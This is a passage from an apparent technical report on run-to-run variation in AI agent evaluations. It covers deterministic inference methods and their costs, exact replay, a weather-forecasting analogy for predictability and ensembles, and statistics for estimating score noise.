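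An agent can also lose many points from one early mistake. In another *SaaS-Bench* task, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client as a person instead of a company. It lost only 1 of 33 points for the mistake itself, but it lost another 9 because later checks looked for the company's invoices and payments and found none.

The second step is to change one part of the setup, such as the memory limit, server, judge or simulated user, and repeat the test the same number of times. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and two identical setups are each run five times, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. A difference of 1 point could therefore easily be chance, while a difference of 6 would almost certainly mean that the setup matters. A formal comparison also needs a tolerance chosen in advance.

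Ding and colleagues show why both steps are necessary. Their repeated tests agreed almost perfectly with one another, yet 23 of the 1,929 verdicts differed from the archived ones in all six repetitions. Seven of these followed a change to the list of required tests. Nine came from tests that needed a website the new setup could not reach. The other seven had no clear explanation and disappeared on a second server. Rebuilding the containers changed 16 majority verdicts. Repeating the tests on the first server alone would have revealed none of these differences between setups.

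When two setups give different results, the difference doesn't show which one is right. Running a reference solution helps, but it can miss a grader that accepts only that solution. Ding and colleagues tested 11 tasks chosen because they seemed vulnerable, using a grader that had no internet access and stored only the packages the reference solutions needed. It accepted every reference solution but rejected 6 of 15 other solutions that the benchmark had accepted. All six passed once their own packages were available. Evaluators therefore also need to test alternative solutions and read some of the trajectories.

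Whether an effect counts as noise or bias can depend on how the evaluator spreads out the runs. If the network is slow one afternoon, ten runs done that afternoon will all score lower. When the runs are spread over several weeks, such slowdowns become random noise and partly average out, which is why Anthropic recommends running evaluations at different times and on different days. Similarly, randomising the order of answers turns a judge's bias towards the first one into noise.

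If the setups are a fair sample of the conditions that matter, the standard deviation of an average over m setups, with n passes in each, is

√(τ²/m + σ²/(mn))

where τ is the standard deviation of the bias between setups and σ is that of the noise within one setup. With τ = 2 points and σ = 1.5, ten passes in one setup give a standard deviation of 2.1 points, while two passes in each of five setups give 1.0. Both plans require ten passes, but the second is about twice as precise.

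## Deterministic inference: methods, costs and limits

An evaluator who controls the inference software can remove most numerical variation instead of averaging over repeated runs. The software can add numbers in a fixed order, use higher-precision arithmetic, or check the generated tokens and correct those that rounding changed. None of these methods alone makes a whole agent run repeatable, because the agent's tools can still return different results.

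### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in which the order of addition depends on the batch size.

For RMSNorm, one core adds up all the squares for a token, even in a small batch. Some cores are then idle, but small batches finish quickly.

The matrix multiplication kernel uses the same tile size and hardware instruction for every batch and never splits a sum between cores. Thinking Machines found it about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's standard library, with a larger gap for very small batches. Gond and colleagues timed the same kernels on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that peak speed was 63 percent lower.

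Attention is harder because the kernel often has to split the cache. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each part rather than choosing the number of parts to suit the batch. For example, it splits a cache of 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232. The splits therefore depend only on the length of the text. The kernel also stores new keys and values in the cache before it starts adding, so it treats cached and new tokens alike.

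In the first speed test, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 requests on one GPU, with about 100 tokens per answer. The inference engine vLLM took 26 seconds in its default mode and 55 seconds with the new kernels. An improvement to attention reduced the 55 seconds to 42. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the new kernels.

vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, now have deterministic modes based on the same idea. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced throughput (tokens processed per second) by 24 to 36 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74 percent for vLLM's mode with much larger models. Both teams were presenting faster alternatives, and they used different models and workloads, so the figures don't show which engine has the lower cost.

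These modes also slow down every request in the batch. SGLang generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but 415 when one of the 11 required deterministic output. This matters less on a server that handles only evaluation runs.

### Higher precision

Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method makes rounding errors much smaller, but the order of addition can still change. It stores the model's weights in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. The conversion is exact because FP32 can represent every BF16 number.

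Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as running it in BF16. LayerCast needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, which would be about a third more than BF16 needs. It probably saves little time, since it still does the arithmetic in FP32.

LayerCast also reduces differences between GPU types and between numbers of GPUs, which batch-invariant kernels do not address. But it doesn't guarantee identical text, and up to 3.4 percent of answers still diverged in Yuan and colleagues' tests. If each of the 31 model calls in a typical agent run carried that risk, about two thirds of runs would diverge somewhere. This is a rough upper estimate, because an agent step is usually shorter than a full answer to a maths problem.

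### Decode, verify and roll back

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, uses the ordinary fast kernels and checks their output afterwards:

1. The server processes the prompt separately from other prompts, which makes the first token reproducible.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens in whatever batch is running, but doesn't release them yet.
3. It runs the same model over those tokens again in a single pass of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few. Because the size never changes, the order of addition doesn't either.
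4. If the two passes agree, the server releases the tokens. If they disagree, it keeps everything before the disagreement, uses the checking pass's token at that position, discards the rest and continues from there.

The server also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass. Without this step, the old rounding differences would remain in the cache and affect later tokens, as Khan and Kumar R found with speculative decoding.

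Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, but checking many means regenerating more of them after a mismatch. The server regenerated 6.8 percent of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46 percent when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches of tokens from several requests together.

LLM-42's main advantage is that it only has to check the requests that need deterministic answers. In the test where one request in 11 needed them, it generated 911 tokens per second, 2 percent fewer than in the ordinary mode. When every request needs checking, as in an evaluation, the results are mixed. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's deterministic mode at high load. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the server rejected 18 percent of tokens for Qwen3-8B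 and 45 percent for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, possibly because small differences sent tokens to different experts.

The current version can't reuse cached text from earlier turns, which is a serious drawback for agents. If each of 31 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a server with a cache processes 31,000 prompt tokens over the whole run. Without a cache, it processes the full history again at each step, for a total of 496,000 tokens.

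### Padding the batch

Most fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, therefore keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone and always generates in batches of 256, so if 40 requests are active, it fills the other 216 positions with dummy tokens. Position can still affect results when attention is split or when results from several GPUs are combined, so CoRun turns off attention splitting during generation and combines GPU results in a fixed order. Each request also has its own sequence of random numbers, which it keeps if it moves to another position.

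In one test with 32 requests, generating a token for each took 19.4 milliseconds in vLLM's ordinary mode, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 in vLLM's deterministic mode. Across all workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than the deterministic mode's. The gain was smallest when a few very long requests were still running after the others had finished, since most of the batch was then padding. Agent evaluations can have the same problem, because a few runs last far longer than the rest and agents send no requests while their tools are running.

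Zhao and colleagues prove that other requests cannot change CoRun's output if the hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same. They also ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first one at a time and then together, with a fixed seed at temperature 0.6. All tokens and token probabilities matched exactly. The answers were at most eight tokens long, so few tokens could have changed, but comparing the probabilities would also reveal rounding differences too small to change a token. The state of the prefix cache is not among the things the proof allows to vary, so its effect needs a separate test when CoRun is used for agents.

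| Method | Identical tokens guaranteed? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes, on the same hardware and software | 24 to 36% lower throughput in SGLang, up to 74% in vLLM |
| LayerCast | No, but differences are rare, even between GPU types | About a third more memory than BF16 |
| LLM-42 | Yes, on the same hardware and software | 2% lower throughput with one deterministic request in 11, much more if all are |
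| CoRun | Yes, on the same hardware and software | 68% more time per generated token in one test |

### What can still vary

Even with the three methods that guarantee identical tokens, a new GPU model or software update can change the numerical results. Zhao and colleagues point to kernels that add values in a fixed tree-shaped order and give the same result on different numbers of GPUs, but these kernels don't remove differences between types of hardware.

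With a hosted model, the provider decides whether to use any of these methods and can also replace the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers may introduce a new version under an old name without announcing it. Fixed seeds and deterministic kernels cannot make the new version reproduce the old one's answers.

Deterministic arithmetic also does nothing about changes in the environment, such as a web search that returns a different page.

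### What exact replay is good for

Exact replay lets an engineer examine data that wasn't recorded during the original run. If an agent deletes the wrong file at step 40, the engineer can replay the first 39 steps and look at the logits for step 40 to see if the agent nearly took a different action. Replay also helps with bugs in the inference software that appear only with certain batches, which Gond and colleagues give as one use of deterministic inference.

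In an audit, a third party can rerun a disputed run and compare every token with the transcript. A match is strong evidence that the transcript is genuine, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because a small difference in the setup could also cause it.

Researchers can also change one thing and know that the change caused any difference in the output. In the Django example, they could restart the run from the 94th token with each of the two phrases, though they would still need many seeds to compare failure rates.

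### Recording the tools as well

To replay an agent run exactly, the evaluator also has to record what each tool returned. During the replay, the scaffold supplies the stored output instead of running the command again. The agent then sees the same web pages and timestamps, and it can't send an email or delete a file a second time. If the replay still diverges, the cause must be in the model, the server or the scaffold.

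The recording is useful only while the agent makes the same calls, because it contains no response to a new command. To continue the run after a new command, the evaluator needs a saved copy of the environment from that point, including its files and databases.

A recording is useful even if the model can't be run deterministically. Mandl and colleagues argue that tracing how a result came about doesn't require repeating it exactly. They recommend keeping the starting state, the prompt, the model version and settings, the tool permissions, the steps taken and the reason for accepting the result. With this record and a saved environment, an evaluator can give the model the recorded history up to any step and continue from there repeatedly. The continuations will differ from the original, but they can show how often the same situation leads to the same mistake. Keeping the record and the environment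 takes storage and some engineering, but doesn't slow down the model.

### Does determinism hide risk?

Joshi and colleagues object to making deterministic inference the norm. Greedy decoding shows only one of the many answers a model could give. If each sampled answer has a probability q of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 1 percent and 16 samples, this is about 15 percent. A tester who sees only a harmless greedy answer would record no risk. Joshi and colleagues call this an illusion of robustness and argue that it grows as models become more capable. The second claim has weak support because their main table comparing models presents the results as simulations, but the formula does not depend on that claim.

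The argument is a sound objection to testing only with greedy decoding, but not to deterministic arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism as excluding sampling, yet software can sample deterministically, as SGLang's deterministic mode does when given a seed. An evaluator can therefore use 100 seeds to get 100 different runs and repeat any of them exactly. The variation then comes from the evaluator's chosen seeds rather than from server load.

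Joshi and colleagues recommend fixed seeds and a fixed number of samples for evaluations, and they accept exact replay for regression tests, forensic analysis and scientific audits, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

### An agent that fails 2 percent of the time

Suppose an agent does something unsafe in 2 percent of its runs on a task at the usual sampling temperature. The table compares four ways to use 100 runs.

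| Test | Unsafe runs seen | Chance of seeing at least one | Exact replay possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, deterministic | 0 or 100 | Unknown, since the greedy run is not a random draw | Yes |
| One seed, deterministic | 0 or 100 | 2% | Yes |
| 100 random draws, ordinary server | 2 on average | 87% | No |
| 100 seeds, deterministic | 2 on average | 87% | Yes |

The first two tests support the objection because every run in each test is the same, so the measured failure rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. Using 100 seeds solves this problem, but the last two rows show that deterministic arithmetic doesn't improve the estimate of the failure rate. Its benefit is that the evaluator can replay the unsafe runs.

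Deterministic inference reduces the number of runs an evaluator can do if the model's speed is the limit. With a 36 percent loss of throughput, the same budget allows 64 runs instead of 100, and the chance of seeing the behaviour falls from 87 to 73 percent. With a 74 percent loss, it allows 26 runs, and the chance falls to 41 percent. An evaluator who mainly wants to find rare failures may do better with the ordinary mode, more runs and good recordings.

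Replay can also give false confidence in a repair. Suppose two of the 100 seeds produced unsafe runs, and the developer adds a warning to the prompt and reruns those two seeds. Even if the warning does not change the failure rate, the new prompt will probably make both runs diverge from the originals, and each then has a 98 percent chance of being safe. Both would be safe about 96 percent of the time. Testing the repair takes many new seeds. If the failure rate were still 2 percent, 300 new runs would all be safe only about 0.2 percent of the time.

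A developer who chooses the seeds can also select a set that gives favorable results. A set of 100 seeds has a 13 percent chance of producing no unsafe runs, so a developer who tried eight such sets would have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one without an unsafe run. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the list of seeds before the first run and counting every result.

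## How far ahead a run can be predicted

An evaluator who runs an agent on an ordinary server has to accept small numerical errors, much as a weather forecaster has to accept imperfect measurements. Meteorologists have a formula for how long a forecast stays useful despite such imperfections. Whether it applies to language models depends on how numerical errors grow in them.

### Error growth in the atmosphere

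In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a model of convection with only three variables. Two simulations that start from almost the same values stay close for a while, but the gap between them grows roughly exponentially:

gap after time t ≈ d × eᴸᵗ

Here d is the initial error and L is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which the gap grows. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of D can therefore forecast up to a horizon of

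T = (1/L) × ln(D/d)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, apply this to the logistic map, a rule that turns each number x into 4x(1 − x). An error doubles at each step on average, so every extra decimal digit of precision extends the horizon by about 3.3 steps. A computer that works with 10 digits can follow the true sequence for about 33 steps, and one with 20 digits for about 66.

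The formula sets no upper limit on T, because a smaller d always gives a longer horizon. In 1969, Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have a limit. It contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the smallest ones grow fastest and spread to the larger ones, so each halving of the initial error adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, all the halvings together would add no more than eight days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) derives a limit of about 14 days from how the atmosphere's energy is spread across motions of different sizes.

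Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the popular two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report, which extrapolated from an early model whose errors doubled every five days. The later estimates they cite, for the middle latitudes, are slightly longer. Useful forecasts would reach about 15 days if forecasters could cut today's initial errors to a tenth, and errors level off after about 17 days in simulations that begin almost identically.

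Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for the limit with the physics-based model ICON. They ran sets of five simulations, with starting differences ranging from today's uncertainty down to a thousandth of it, and recorded when the differences reached a quarter of their eventual maximum. Down to about a tenth of today's uncertainty, each reduction extended this horizon by the same amount of time, as the formula predicts. Below that, the gains shrank and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. All the simulations started from a single date in June 2021.

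Weather models that learn from past data behave differently. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), an earlier paper by Selz and Craig, found that one of them, Pangu-Weather, lacked the fast growth of tiny errors. In the 2026 tests, Pangu-Weather and another learned model, Aurora, showed no predictability limit. NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, had a limit of about 17 days on a GPU, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise. When they ran the model on a CPU, both the noise and the limit disappeared.

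*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training data may explain the missing growth. The data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn their average effect without their rapid errors. In the version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time, errors grow slowly and forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, tiny errors grow much faster and forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. A measured growth rate therefore depends on the model's level of detail as well as on the atmosphere.

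Vonich and Hakim used the learned model GraphCast to search for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts for dates in 2020. The resulting forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days, the longest horizon reported here. The search used the weather that followed, so no forecaster could have run it at the time. It also partly compensated for GraphCast's own flaws, since the new starting conditions cut GraphCast's error at ten days by 86 percent but never cut the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by more than 21 percent.

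### Jumps instead of steady growth

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for exponential growth in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, generated answers with greedy decoding, and measured the distance between the hidden states of pairs of runs.

In about 90 percent of pairs, both runs first produced the same tokens, and the distance between them sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance quickly rose to its maximum. Exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly, and Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust overall Lyapunov exponent, so they used the number of tokens before the first divergence instead.

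They still describe the model as chaotic, because tiny changes can lead to very different texts while the hidden states stay bounded. Their evidence of sensitivity is convincing for this one model. But near ties between tokens would produce the same jumps without exponential growth, so the jumps are weak evidence that the weather formula applies.

Another of their experiments, which limited the model's attention to a fixed-size window of recent tokens, suggests why early differences matter in long runs. When the window was moderate in size, the altered prompt eventually fell outside it, and runs that had produced identical tokens until then never diverged. When the window was large enough to keep the prompt, the runs diverged after a delay. An agent usually keeps its whole history in its input, so a difference at the start can still change a token much later.

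Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews about 200 papers and lists the Lyapunov exponent for text generation as unmeasured. A table in the review marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues. Both entries can be right, because Jaca and colleagues measured divergence but found no reliable growth rate to put into the horizon formula. Farid also notes that the system's state is the whole context, which grows with every token, so standard results about long-run behaviour do not apply directly. The review treats agents that receive feedback from tools as an open question.

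### What higher precision gains

Higher precision extends the prediction horizon by different amounts under exponential growth and the per-token flip model. With exponential growth, halving the error adds a fixed ln(2)/L tokens to the horizon. In the flip model, the risk at each token is proportional to the error, so halving the error doubles the horizon. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, derives a similar contrast for models that predict an environment. If errors are amplified, the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If they only add up, they use up the tolerated error at a constant rate, so halving them doubles the horizon.

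The table shows how far apart the two predictions are. It uses an illustrative BF16 flip rate of 0.4 percent, and L is set so that both models give the same prediction for FP16.

| Format | Error compared with BF16 | Half of pairs diverged, exponential growth | Half of pairs diverged, flip model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 170 tokens | 170 tokens |
| FP16 | 1/8 | 1,400 tokens | 1,400 tokens |
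| FP32 | 1/6,900 | about 5,000 tokens | about 1.2 million tokens |

The FP32 results of Yuan and colleagues fit the flip model much better than they fit exponential growth. On AIME'24, the length of their reasoning models' answers varied by about 9,000 tokens between setups in BF16, so many answers must have been longer than 5,000 tokens. In FP32, the lengths did not vary. With exponential growth, most of the long answers would have diverged in FP32 too.

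The flip model underestimates how often FP32 answers diverge on the hardest coding problems, possibly because these problems produce more near ties. In either model, higher precision delays the first divergence but cannot bring two runs back together afterwards.

### Saturation

The difference between two simulations of the atmosphere stops growing when they are no more alike than two unrelated days. Meteorologists call this saturation, and the growth rate has to be measured before it happens. There is little time to do this in language-model runs, because the distance between hidden states saturates soon after the first changed token.

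Saturation complicates the results of *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027). Yi and Song gave one model the same eight coding tasks through six scaffolds, which they call harnesses. The model predicted how its beliefs about each task would develop over the next 1 to 20 steps. Yi and Song then scored, from 0 to 1, how much the final beliefs differed from those under a plain reference scaffold.

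The average difference was 0.41 after one step and 0.45 after 20, with ups and downs in between. Part of the score could rise little or not at all, because after one step the recommended next actions already differed as much as the scale allowed, and the beliefs about constraints almost as much. The difference between numerical forecasts started at only 0.04 and rose to 0.13 by step 20.

The study is also only indirect evidence about real runs, because the model imagined the steps without taking any action and a new scaffold is a much larger disturbance than a rounding error. Measuring how fast live runs drift apart would require starting them from nearly identical conditions and comparing them with a metric that doesn't saturate immediately.

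### Weather and climate

A distribution can be stable even when individual trajectories can be predicted only a short way ahead. Climate, for example, is a distribution over the trajectories that weather can take. How often it rains in Oslo in June is well known, although nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next June.

A pass@1 of 34 percent estimates how often runs succeed, without predicting which ones will. Early divergence does not undermine that estimate. In nano-agent with greedy decoding, half of DeepSWE-preview's runs had diverged by token 56, yet the standard deviation of its score was only 1.0 percentage point. The short prediction horizon matters when someone presents a single transcript as evidence of what the agent will do next time, because that requires predicting an individual run.

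Meteorologists can average over one long record of the atmosphere, but an agent's run ends, so the evaluator needs many separate runs. The distribution holds only under the conditions of the test. A new model version or a tighter memory limit can shift it, as a change in greenhouse gases shifts the climate.

### When the outcome is settled

An evaluator may also want to know when a run's outcome becomes predictable. Runs with different wording often end the same way, so the point where they first diverge is not a good measure of this. The measure described here is a proposal, not an established method.

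1. Run the agent several times on one task, and save its history and environment at step t of each run.
2. Continue each saved run K times, with new random draws.
3. Calculate q, the share of continuations that succeed. This estimates p(t), the chance of success from that point.

At the start, p(t) is the same for every run and equals the overall success rate p. At the end, it is 1 for runs that succeeded and 0 for runs that failed. The share of the outcome's variance that is settled by step t is

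S(t) = Var(p(t)) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is the variance of a pass/fail result with success rate p, so S(t) rises from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. This variance is also the largest possible improvement in the Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, over always predicting p.

The estimates q vary by chance even when every saved run has the same p(t), so their variance is too large. To correct for this, the evaluator subtracts the mean of q(1 − q)/(K − 1) from the variance of q.

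Suppose an agent solves a task half the time and takes about 50 steps. The evaluator saves ten runs at steps 5, 20 and 40 and continues each run ten times from each point. At step 20, the fractions of continuations that succeed, q, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Their variance is 0.118. The mean of q(1 − q) is 0.144, and dividing it by 9 gives a correction of 0.016. The share of the outcome variance settled by step 20 is then (0.118 − 0.016)/0.25, or 41 percent.

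| Saved at step | Values of q | Variance of q | Correction | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.013 | 0.026 | −5% |
| 20 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.016 | 41% |
| 40 | five at 0 or 0.1, five at 0.9 or 1 | 0.238 | 0.004 | 94% |

The true share cannot be negative, so the negative value at step 5 means that almost nothing is settled yet. Without the correction, that value would have been 5 percent.

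A usable horizon for agents is the number of steps that remain when the share settled first reaches one half. In the example, linear interpolation between the last two values puts this point at about step 24, so the horizon is about 26 steps. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, so the evaluator should fix it beforehand. If a safety evaluator counts an unwanted behaviour as the outcome, a steep rise in the share between two steps would show which part of the transcript to read closely.

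### Studies that continue partial runs

Several research groups already continue agents from intermediate points, mainly to train them. *TSR* (2026) tries several possible actions at a point in a multi-turn task and continues each to the end several times. The average result for each action estimates the chance of success after it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) arranges runs as trees, so many continuations share a beginning that the agent generates only once. Its formula for the chance of success at a given point, the same quantity as p(t), averages over the agent's possible next actions.

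Training methods often choose starting points that are useful for training, which would distort a measurement. When no run in a group earns the full reward, *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) keeps the best run up to its last helpful search and regenerates the rest. If an evaluator saved only promising runs, p(t) would be too high and would probably vary too little, so the saved runs need to be a random sample.

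Others have restarted a model's written reasoning partway through. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) divides a reasoning text into smaller thoughts and has the same model complete the answer from the end of each one. This shows how the answer changes as the reasoning proceeds, but one completion per point is not enough to estimate the probability of an answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and Rajamanoharan (2025) resample repeatedly to measure how resilient individual sentences in the reasoning are.

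*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a robotics study, first ran a robot's control model on 720 combinations of task and scene, with 16 seeds each, to see whether another complete attempt would succeed. A second experiment isolated the effect of one choice, which the first did not, by returning to a single recorded moment, trying different actions there and using the same control model for the rest of the attempt.

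Using a trained predictor could take less compute than continuing runs. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes one that reads a partial trajectory and stops the run if it is at least 90 percent confident of the outcome. On Tau2-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, it stopped 45 percent of runs early, predicted the outcome correctly for 84 percent of those, and saved 20 percent of all steps. On AgentClinic, a medical benchmark, its accuracy was near chance.

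Predictions like those on AgentClinic may be poor because the outcomes were still undecided, or because they were already decided in ways the predictor did not detect. Continuing the runs would distinguish these cases. Good predictions can also mislead, because a predictor applied to many tasks may partly be detecting which ones are hard. S(t) avoids this problem by comparing runs of the same task.

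Asking a language model for a prediction also takes little compute. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) shows a model part of a trajectory and asks for the probability that the agent will finish the task within its remaining steps. An evaluator could check these estimates against real continuations on a few tasks before relying on them for others.

### Practical obstacles

The measurement takes a lot of compute. In the example, the continuations from all three points add up to about 170 full runs for one task. Even so, with only ten saved runs, the estimate of 41 percent could easily be off by 15 points. For a share of about that size, saving more runs and continuing each three or four times would be more efficient. K must be at least 2, because the correction divides by K − 1.

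The analysis takes much more compute when the behaviour is rare. If an agent does something unsafe in 2 percent of runs, a random sample of ten saved runs will probably include none that lead to the unsafe behaviour. The evaluator can deliberately include runs that ended badly, but then has to give them less weight when calculating the variance.

Saving the environment is often harder than saving the text. If the agent has started a server, opened a database connection or logged in to a website, the evaluator must save that state as well as the files. If the run includes a simulated customer, the evaluator must also save the customer's conversation history. The evaluator cannot freeze outside services, so a continuation a week later may run against a changed website or a different version of the model. Each continuation must also start with only the time and tokens that the original run had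 left.

Saving a run is simplest between tool calls, when the model has finished one step and has not begun the next. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, as some do, the evaluator may be unable to restore the model's full input.

Step numbers can also be misleading, because at step 20 one run may be testing a finished repair while another is still looking for the right file. Saving each run at a comparable event, such as the first edit to a file, would make the values of p(t) easier to interpret, but some runs may never reach that event. Runs that end before the chosen point should stay in the calculation with a p(t) of 0 or 1, because leaving them out would make the outcome look less settled than it is.

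## Repeated runs as an ensemble

Weather forecasters can't predict the atmosphere very far ahead with a single forecast, so they run many from slightly different starting conditions and look at how widely the results scatter. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. An evaluator who repeats a benchmark ten times also has an ensemble, and can use some of the same methods to judge how much to trust the results.

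### How weather centres build an ensemble

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run ensembles since 1992. It now starts 51 15-day forecasts twice a day, one from its best estimate of the current atmosphere and 50 from altered versions of that estimate. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) explains how the centre chooses the alterations.

Some of the perturbations represent measurement errors. The centre produces 50 starting states from the observations, each time adding random noise about as large as the instruments' estimated errors. According to ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)*, the centre also varies soil moisture, sea-surface temperature and sea ice.

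The centre then adds disturbances built from singular vectors, the patterns that grow fastest over the next 48 hours. The model's state has about a billion dimensions, so 50 random disturbances could easily miss the unstable directions. If the members then stayed close together, forecasters could not tell whether the weather was predictable or the disturbances had missed those directions.

The early ensembles varied only the starting state, because forecasters thought errors in it mattered most. Since 1998, ECMWF has also varied the model's physics. The current scheme randomly alters 27 uncertain elements in the formulas for processes such as convection, cloud and radiation.

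The spread, the standard deviation across the members, indicates how much to trust a particular day's forecast, but it predicts only the typical size of the error. Even in a perfectly reliable ensemble, the error for a given spread varies considerably, according to *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015).

### Testing whether the spread is right

An ensemble is reliable if the real outcome behaves like one more member. Suppose the M members are independent draws from a distribution with variance s², and the outcome is another draw from it. The average squared distance from the centre of the distribution is s² for the outcome and s²/M for the mean of the members. The expected squared gap between the two is the sum:

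mean squared error of the ensemble mean = s² + s²/M = ((M + 1)/M) × s²

In practice, forecasters average both sides over many forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give the test in this form. The factor is 1.02 for 50 members and 1.2 for five. If a five-member ensemble has an average variance of 4, the squared error should average 4.8. An average of 9 would mean the spread is too small or the forecasts are biased.

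The rank histogram tests the same property by counting how often the outcome falls in each position among the members, sorted from lowest to highest. With nine members there are ten possible positions, and if the ensemble is reliable, each should come up equally often over many forecasts, which gives a flat histogram. The outcome should then fall below or above all the members in 20 percent of forecasts. If the spread is too small, this happens more often and the histogram is U-shaped. A dome shape suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests bias.

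Developers of learned weather models use both tests. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 50-member ensemble had slightly too much spread for the first 24 hours and then too little, after which the histogram gradually became flatter.

Passing the tests does not prove that an ensemble is reliable. Hamill (2001) showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram, and that biases that depend on the situation can produce a U shape. Dirkson and Buehner describe a case in which forecasters could make an ensemble pass both tests by adding random noise to every member, although the noise would make the forecasts worse.

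### What to vary in an agent ensemble

For an agent, an ensemble member can be a single run or, if the evaluator is measuring a benchmark score, an evaluation pass. The evaluator has to choose what may differ between members based on the question they want to answer.

| What varies | Question the spread answers |
|---|---|
| Seed | How much would the result change if the same team repeated the test? |
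| Batch and hardware, with the seed fixed | How much of the variation comes from the servers? |
| Environment, such as memory, network or simulated customer | Would the result hold under other test conditions? |
| Wording of the prompt | Would it hold for users who ask for the same thing differently? |
| Scaffold | Does it describe the model, or only the model in one scaffold? |

Varying the seed is simpler than perturbing a weather model. Users' runs also involve random draws, so new seeds reproduce the real variation, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how large a perturbation should be. The evaluator also doesn't need anything like singular vectors to measure ordinary variation, because almost any change soon makes two runs diverge.

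Perturbations to the wording of the prompt are harder to choose. ECMWF can estimate the errors of a thermometer, but there is no agreed distribution of how people might phrase a request. The spread depends on which paraphrases the evaluator writes, so any report of the spread has to include them or explain how they were chosen.

The choice of scaffold can matter more than any other factor in the table. On the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four scaffolds, and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 22 points between two. Gemini 3 Pro's scores spanned only 4 points across four scaffolds. Averaging over scaffolds makes sense for a claim about the model in general, but a company that uses only one scaffold needs the result for that scaffold.

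Forecasters can test an ensemble against the weather that later occurs. An agent evaluation has no such outcome, so the evaluator needs another comparison, such as a pass run by another laboratory. If five passes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the other laboratory's score should typically differ from their average by about 1.6 points, the square root of 1.2 × 1.5². A gap of 6 points, as large as the one that memory limits caused in Anthropic's experiment, would show that the five passes left out an important source of variation.

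A rank histogram would need many such comparisons, and they would have to be independent, as Hamill stresses for weather data. Comparisons of similar agents on one benchmark are not independent.

### How much the score of one pass varies

The earlier formula for the variance of a single-pass score adds up p(1 − p) over a fixed set of N tasks and divides by N², where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. Since p(1 − p) = p − p², and the averages of p and p² are pass@1 and pass^2, the formula becomes

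variance of the score = (1/N²) × Σ (p − p²) = (pass@1 − pass^2)/N

Two passes over the benchmark are enough for a first estimate of the score's run-to-run standard deviation. If a task succeeds with probability p, two runs of it end differently with probability 2p(1 − p). Half the share of tasks on which the two passes disagree therefore estimates the average of p(1 − p), which equals pass@1 − pass^2. If the passes disagree on 110 of 500 tasks, or 22 percent, the estimated standard deviation is √(0.11/500), or about 1.5 percentage points.

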